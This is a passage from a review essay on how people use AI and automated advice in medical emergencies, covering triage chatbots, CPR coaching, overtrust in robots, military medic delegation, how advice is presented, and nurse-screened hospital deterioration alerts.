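The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. Participants assigned a model had to consult it at least once per scenario. Those in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

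The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The rest of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

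The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Some users handled errors well, though, and one withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

Poor communication explains less of the failure to choose the right action. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time overall, and copying the model's stand-alone answer every time would have raised their score by only about 13 percentage points. The models' own answers were wrong in more than four cases out of ten, which is a serious limitation in a tool for deciding whether to call an ambulance.

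All three models are now obsolete, and the participants were calm people completing a paid online task. Newer models may choose better actions and ask better questions, but higher medical exam scores would not establish that they help the public. Bean and colleagues found that a model sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. When another language model simulated the patients, it did better than the real participants and was a poor predictor of their results.

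This makes it hard to interpret the impressive results of some newer systems. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) ties a chatbot to 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot followed them correctly 99.1% of the time, but the conversations were simulated. *ALLMTS* (2026) has a language model work through the guidelines that telephone nurses use and applies a fixed rule to reach the recommendation. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 47% for a language model asked directly. However, it worked from brief intake notes, so the test didn't measure whether it could get a worried person to mention the right symptoms. Fixed guidelines are a promising way to make advice more consistent, as long as the user's answers are reliable.

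### Spoken resuscitation advice

Someone doing chest compressions can't comfortably type or read. In February 2023, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues asked four voice assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana) eight questions each about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) (*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, 2023). Only four of the 32 replies gave spoken instructions, and nine suggested calling the emergency services. Nearly half had nothing to do with CPR. ChatGPT 3.5, tested by text, gave relevant information for all eight questions and instructions for six.

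Early chatbots also performed poorly as dispatchers. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, describes a test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in which a bystander was unsure whether the victim was breathing. In five of ten attempts, the chatbot did not ask for the address.

Newer systems give much better instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a study published in May 2026. In simulated emergencies, six widely used models covered an average of 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast. They covered 70% of a more demanding list that included letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built their own system, ChatCPR, from dispatcher training materials and compared its instructions with those that dispatchers gave in 12 real emergency calls.

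| Checklist items met in the 12 calls | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| More advanced steps | 63% | 99% |

John Ayers, one of the researchers, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that ChatCPR's one lapse was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

The checklists favour ChatCPR somewhat, because the researchers built it to follow the guidelines that the checklists measure. A dispatcher may skip an item to start compressions sooner, or because the caller is already doing it. All 12 recordings came from calls in which the dispatcher had given CPR instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence about recognising a cardiac arrest. With so few calls, the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as about one call in five even if none occurred in these 12.

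No caller in those emergencies heard ChatCPR's instructions. In the interview *ChatCPR*, Desai, Ayers and Horvat (2026) call for trials with real callers and describe voice activation as a goal. They don't yet know how well the system would work amid crying or background noise, or whether it would help callers start compressions sooner.

Better instructions don't always lead to better chest compressions. In *Effects of an Automated External Defibrillator With Additional Video Instructions*, medical students working on a manikin found the video helpful, but their resuscitation was no better overall and they released the chest incorrectly more often. *Inverse Association Between Bystander Use of Audiovisual Feedback* (Obling, Hassager and colleagues, 2022) found that patients in Denmark were less likely to regain a pulse when bystanders had used an AED's coaching feedback. That study was observational,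 so the feedback may not have caused the difference. For now, a bystander with a phone should call the emergency number first, which also dispatches an ambulance.

### Following a robot that had just failed

People may follow a machine in an emergency even when they have good reason not to. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead each participant to a room, then set off fire alarms and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions out, including the half it had guided badly minutes before. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

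Dietvorst's group found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned forecasting software after seeing it make a mistake. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, reports the researchers' suggestion that the pressure of the emergency had made the robot an authority figure. He adds that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Experiments with calm participants may therefore underestimate how readily bystanders would obey.

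The robot experiment is weak evidence on its own, though. All 13 people followed a robot that had performed badly, but the true share who would refuse could still be about 20%. The participants were also in a university building, and the researchers had told them to follow the robot. They may have trusted the researchers or suspected that the fire was staged. Obeying also didn't require anyone to hurt a patient. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that frightened people will catch a chatbot's mistakes. An AED doesn't rely on people to catch mistakes, because it blocks most unnecessary shocks itself.

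### Space and the battlefield

Astronauts on the way to Mars could not get live help from a doctor. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes each way, so advice on a cardiac arrest would arrive far too late. NASA and Google announced a prototype medical assistant for such crews in 2025. A crew member would have some medical training and could practise with the system for months, so Bean's participants are an imperfect comparison. But the crew would also have to describe the patient correctly, and a wrong instruction could use up drugs they cannot replace.

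On the battlefield, a medic may have to choose between patients because there are too few doctors. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a programme called In the Moment to study whether medics would delegate such choices to software. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the aim as building algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans. The programme focuses on dilemmas with no agreed right answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first.

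In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured how each participant made medical decisions, including how much it mattered to them whether a patient was to blame for the situation or belonged to their own unit. Participants then saw decisions from AI systems that resembled them to different degrees, and rated their trust in each system.

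Medics trusted a system more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between a system matched to them and an unmatched one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority. Medics did not have the option of keeping the decision themselves, so the 85% doesn't show how often they would delegate if they did.

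A medic's similarity to the software is also a questionable reason to trust it with patients. A medic who favours his own unit may prefer a system that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who gets treated first. Matching the software to the medic's preferences is easier to defend when two patients need care equally urgently. If one is bleeding faster, the software should put that patient first, whatever the medic prefers.

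British researchers have run a similar trial in which participants could decide whether they trusted a "medic" enough to delegate at all. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, describes sessions in October 2025 but gives no results. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, so a willingness to delegate would show trust in a like-minded colleague, and they might be less willing if they knew it was software. The American programme has moved on to delegation with no human supervising each decision, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of its contractors.

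## How can advice be presented so that people judge it well?

Unlike an AED, most medical software relies on people to catch its errors. Designers have tried to help them by changing how the advice is worded, when it is given or how it reaches the bedside. Any of these changes may lead people to follow less of the wrong advice, as intended, but also less of the right advice.

A warning label can also make people reject correct advice, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI gives nurses 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A new label cuts the share of wrong recommendations they accept from 50% to 30%, and the share of right ones from 85% to 80%. The nurses then follow 10 fewer wrong recommendations and about 48 fewer right ones. The label is worth having only if following a wrong recommendation does nearly five times as much harm as following a right one does good.

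### A recommendation or a flag

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the wording of advice on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same story could be about a white man for one participant and an African-American Muslim for another.

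One group decided without AI. The others had advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. Training an existing model on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create the bias. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only whether the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, with no flag where it would have recommended medical help.

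Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about one and a half times as high for African-American men as for white men, and for Muslims as for men whose religion the summary left out. Biased flags produced no significant difference by race or religion.

The table shows how strongly advice to call the police influenced people, as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no influence.

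| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Other people, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Other people, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If clinicians would otherwise call the police for 30% of the men, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to 55%, and one of 1.57 raises it to 40%.

The flag clearly protected people from the biased model. But among non-clinicians it also removed most of the unbiased model's influence, so they seem to have avoided the bias by ignoring the software, and would have done about as well with no advice. Clinicians may have been more discerning, since the unbiased model's flags influenced them and the biased model's did not, though a rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that this difference is borderline. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for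 the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a biased model that raised fewer flags might have influenced them.

The experiment measured bias and influence, not whether each choice was correct, so it can't show what people lost by ignoring the unbiased flags. Even software that only describes a situation can favour certain goals and values, as the philosophical paper *Owning Decisions* points out. In the experiment, someone chose to flag the risk that the man would be violent, and not the risk that the police would hurt him.

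### Where a plain recommendation did better

Based on earlier research, Sivaraman and colleagues expected less directive advice to also help doctors who treat sepsis, but they found the opposite. Their software searches old records for the 100 cases most similar to the patient's current condition and recommends the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. They first compared its choices with the original doctors' choices in the records of 6,928 patients, using the same kind of estimate the AI Clinician's developers used.

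Overall, the software's choices scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that mostly reflects survival. This advantage disappeared in complex cases. The software scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. These results don't prove that the software was worse than the doctors in such cases, but both are significantly worse than its results in simpler ones. Severity of illness made little difference. A hospital that checked only the average would have missed that the software was weakest in the cases where doctors most want help.

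The researchers took six complex cases from real records for an experiment with 228 American critical care doctors. Each doctor treated four to six of the patients and chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. One case, picked at random, came without advice. Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's output, and a doctor's choice counted as best if it had the panel's top rating for that patient.

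| What the doctor saw | Share of choices that were best | Share if the doctor had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a plain recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. They also did nine points better than doctors given no advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The experiment is therefore good evidence that presentation matters, but not that doctors do better with the software than without it.

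Doctors given mostly poor recommendations did well because they often moved only part of the way towards the recommended treatment. They chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment, one step away in either fluid or vasopressor, also rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although that rise, taken alone, could be chance. When the recommendation was good, this share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

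One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs. Among doctors who saw the software's recommendation, a plan to start a vasopressor only if fluid did not work became 24 percentage points more common. The software could not have suggested this plan, because its options did not include conditional treatments.

This adjustment worked because the poor advice was usually close to a good treatment. If the best treatment had been at the opposite end of the range, a doctor who moved one step towards the recommendation would have chosen a worse treatment. The researchers added this analysis after collecting their data, and six patients are too few to show how often bad advice is close to a good treatment.

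Less directive advice could be just as hard to resist. When a list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, doctors' use of it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. One who saw several options complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

### How both results can hold

In both experiments, a plain recommendation strongly influenced people, and did so about as strongly when the advice was bad as when it was good. The harm depended on what other options people had. An intensive care doctor can give a little less fluid than the software recommends, but a crisis line worker can only send the police or not send them.

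The doctors also knew enough to make that adjustment. More than three-quarters rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, whereas few clinicians are experts in predicting whether a stranger will turn violent.

The less directive formats also differed between the two experiments. The flag in the crisis line experiment gave one fact and no suggested action, while the lists in the sepsis experiment gave doctors several actions to compare, which took more thought. A closer equivalent of the flag would have been to show a risk of death without recommending a treatment, which Sivaraman's group did not test.

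A reasonable policy would be to give experienced doctors a plain recommendation for doses they can adjust, and to use flags for all-or-nothing decisions where the software may be biased, though neither experiment tested this. It may also be best not to use software for routine steps. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by Sivaraman's group, critical care clinicians were annoyed when AI intervened in standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, and were more receptive to advice on how much fluid to give.

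### Showing doubt

Another approach is to warn people when advice is likely to be wrong. An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues found that AI-trained doctors scored much lower with flawed advice than with sound advice. In 2026, they tested such a warning in a trial of 72 doctors with similar training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Some doctors, chosen at random, also received a "nudge", a change to the display that steers attention without restricting choices.

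The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Next to each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating for that case, as a number and a traffic light. The rating came from three language models from different companies, including the model that gave the advice. According to the trial's registration, the light was green only if the three models' average confidence was 100%. It was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange in between.

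Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that a display can improve how doctors handle a chatbot's advice. But the score combines flawed and sound recommendations, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected each. Doctors could have gained about 15 points on the flawed cases and nothing on the sound ones, or gained 20 on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the sound ones. The second outcome might do more harm than good in a hospital where most of the advice is sound. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

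Planted errors may also be easier for other language models to notice than ChatGPT's own errors. The models learn from much of the same text, so the others may share its mistakes, and the light could be green when the advice is wrong. A trial with ChatGPT's own errors would test this.

Even a good warning light will often be red for advice that is right. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light is red for 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, a doctor will see 125 red lights, 95 of them for advice that is right. Red should therefore mean "check this", not "refuse it". The colours also need explaining. In Pakistan red stood for low confidence, but in the Swedish ambulance trial it stood for high confidence, and dispatchers there followed high- and low-confidence advice about equally often. A responder who moved between two such systems could easily mistake low confidence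 for high.

Doctors in the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues did not look at explanations significantly more when the dose was dangerous. Explanations could be used instead of a confidence rating, but they take longer to read.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can also withhold its answer until the clinician has entered one, as Kempt and Nagel proposed. Gaube and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis first may fixate on it and focus on whatever fits it.

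People can still take advice after committing to their own answer. In the Imperial simulation, doctors prescribed a dose before seeing the AI's, and Festor and colleagues report that they still changed the prescription in 105 of 228 cases (46%). But the dermatologists who ignored correct advice nine times out of ten had also answered first. Answering first, which protects people from bad advice, might also make them less willing to accept good advice.

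How people respond to the advice also matters. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They changed classifications about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves as because it had shown them something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the usual reason was trust in the AI. A resident who becomes more confident without looking at the scan again gains nothing from the second opinion and may be less likely to catch an error later.

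A trial could settle much of this by giving two groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice, one group before they enter a plan and the other after. It should count how often each group rejects good advice as well as how often it accepts bad advice. Until then, entering a plan first looks sensible for a drug dose or a diagnosis, where it adds a minute at most. It is a bad idea for suspected cardiac arrest, where that minute matters more than getting the dispatcher's independent opinion.

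### Passing alerts through a nurse

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California use a system that does not show the software's output to ward staff (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). Every hour, a program estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse at a remote centre reads the patient's record and phones a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse has no patients of her own, so she can go to the bedside, assess the patient and contact the doctor. The remote nurse then monitors what happens.

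The program raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, few enough for someone to read each flagged patient's record properly. Its 12-hour warning also gives them time to do this. The design would not suit a cardiac arrest alert, which requires an immediate response.

Kaiser introduced the alert system at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019. The researchers compared two groups of hospital stays. In 15,487 stays, the patient reached the alert threshold and staff responded. In another 28,462, the patient would have triggered an alert, but the system was not yet running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients had died in the group with the system and 20.4% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences such as age and severity of illness, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate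 that it prevented about 520 deaths a year (plausible range 209 to 831). Patients who did not trigger alerts fared no worse, so the extra attention given to other patients does not seem to have harmed them.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that the remote nurses caused the improvement. Researchers did not randomly assign patients to the system, and most of the hospitals adopted it in an order based on practical considerations. Kaiser also trained staff, standardised the response and made palliative care part of it at the same time. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they can't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. Clinicians at two pilot hospitals had seen the scores directly, also with encouraging results, but nobody compared the two arrangements in a randomised trial.

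Randomised trials of other warning systems have had mixed results. Escobar and colleagues cite one in which alerts to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. NEJM Clinician summarises a later trial of software that analysed nurses' notes as they wrote them, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the software, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This trial is firmer evidence that early warnings can save lives, but it doesn't show that having a remote nurse screen the warnings improves them.

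Screening can also remove correct warnings. In an eight-hospital system that monitors patients with wearable sensors, technicians dismissed about half of the alerts before they reached a nurse, according to *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*. If 20 of every 100 alerts were true and technicians dismissed 48 false ones and 2 true ones, the share of true alerts reaching nurses would rise from 20% to 36%. Nurses would have more reason to respond to each alert, but they would not be warned about two patients in danger. A hospital can learn how many true alerts its technicians dismiss only by tracking what happens to those patients whose alerts were dismissed.

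The remote nurses also screen only the alerts the program produces, and at Kaiser's threshold it detected only 49% of the patients who deteriorated. Ward staff still had to notice the rest themselves. The system could do more harm than good if a hospital treated the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### What a team could rehearse

A team can agree beforehand whether a nurse may refuse an instruction, so that she doesn't have to work it out during an emergency. Some hospitals have already planned part of the response in advance. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital sends deterioration alerts to the patient's nurse and doctor together, with instructions to meet briefly and work through a checklist. Only about one in five alerts was right at the chosen threshold, so a meeting is a more sensible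 response than automatic treatment.

The table shows one way a team might divide the instructions it receives, based on the stakes and how quickly staff can undo a mistake. No trial has tested these rules, and the doctor responsible for the service would have to approve them.

| Instruction | First response | If two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start chest compressions on someone who is unresponsive | Start at once | Continue while someone else checks for normal breathing |
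| Treat a patient for possible sepsis | Examine the patient, repeat the vital signs and look for reasons the treatment could do harm | The bedside nurse may hold a risky treatment until a named doctor decides |
| Moderately change a drug that acts within minutes | Check the pump and the blood pressure reading, then change the dose partway and watch | The doctor in charge decides |
| Give a large dose that nobody can take back | A second person works out the dose without seeing the software's answer | Either person may stop it, and a senior doctor decides |
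| Do something outside the responder's authority | Call the doctor who provides medical direction | That doctor decides |

The team should name the person who settles a disagreement, not just a rank, because "a senior doctor" may be in an operating theatre. It should also set a time limit, say two minutes, after which the nurse takes whichever option would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. For example, the nurse would continue compressions but wait before giving a large infusion of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys.

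A drill should include correct instructions that look strange as well as wrong ones that look plausible. If every surprising instruction in the drill is wrong, staff will learn to refuse surprising instructions. Some scenarios should have no alert, so that staff practise recognising a deteriorating patient without one. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a related pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a web application with a chatbot. However, a classroom exercise in diagnosis is very different from working in a resuscitation team under pressure.

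Drills can reveal a confusing rule or a phone number that nobody answers, but they are too small to measure how often a team makes mistakes. A team that catches all five planted errors could still miss as many as 45% in the long run. To measure the error rate, a hospital needs records of real alerts. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes giving every alert a status, such as "deferred with rationale", so that the next nurse can see what her colleague decided and why. If the hospital also records what happened to those patients, it can find out which refusals were right and change the rules that led to the wrong ones.
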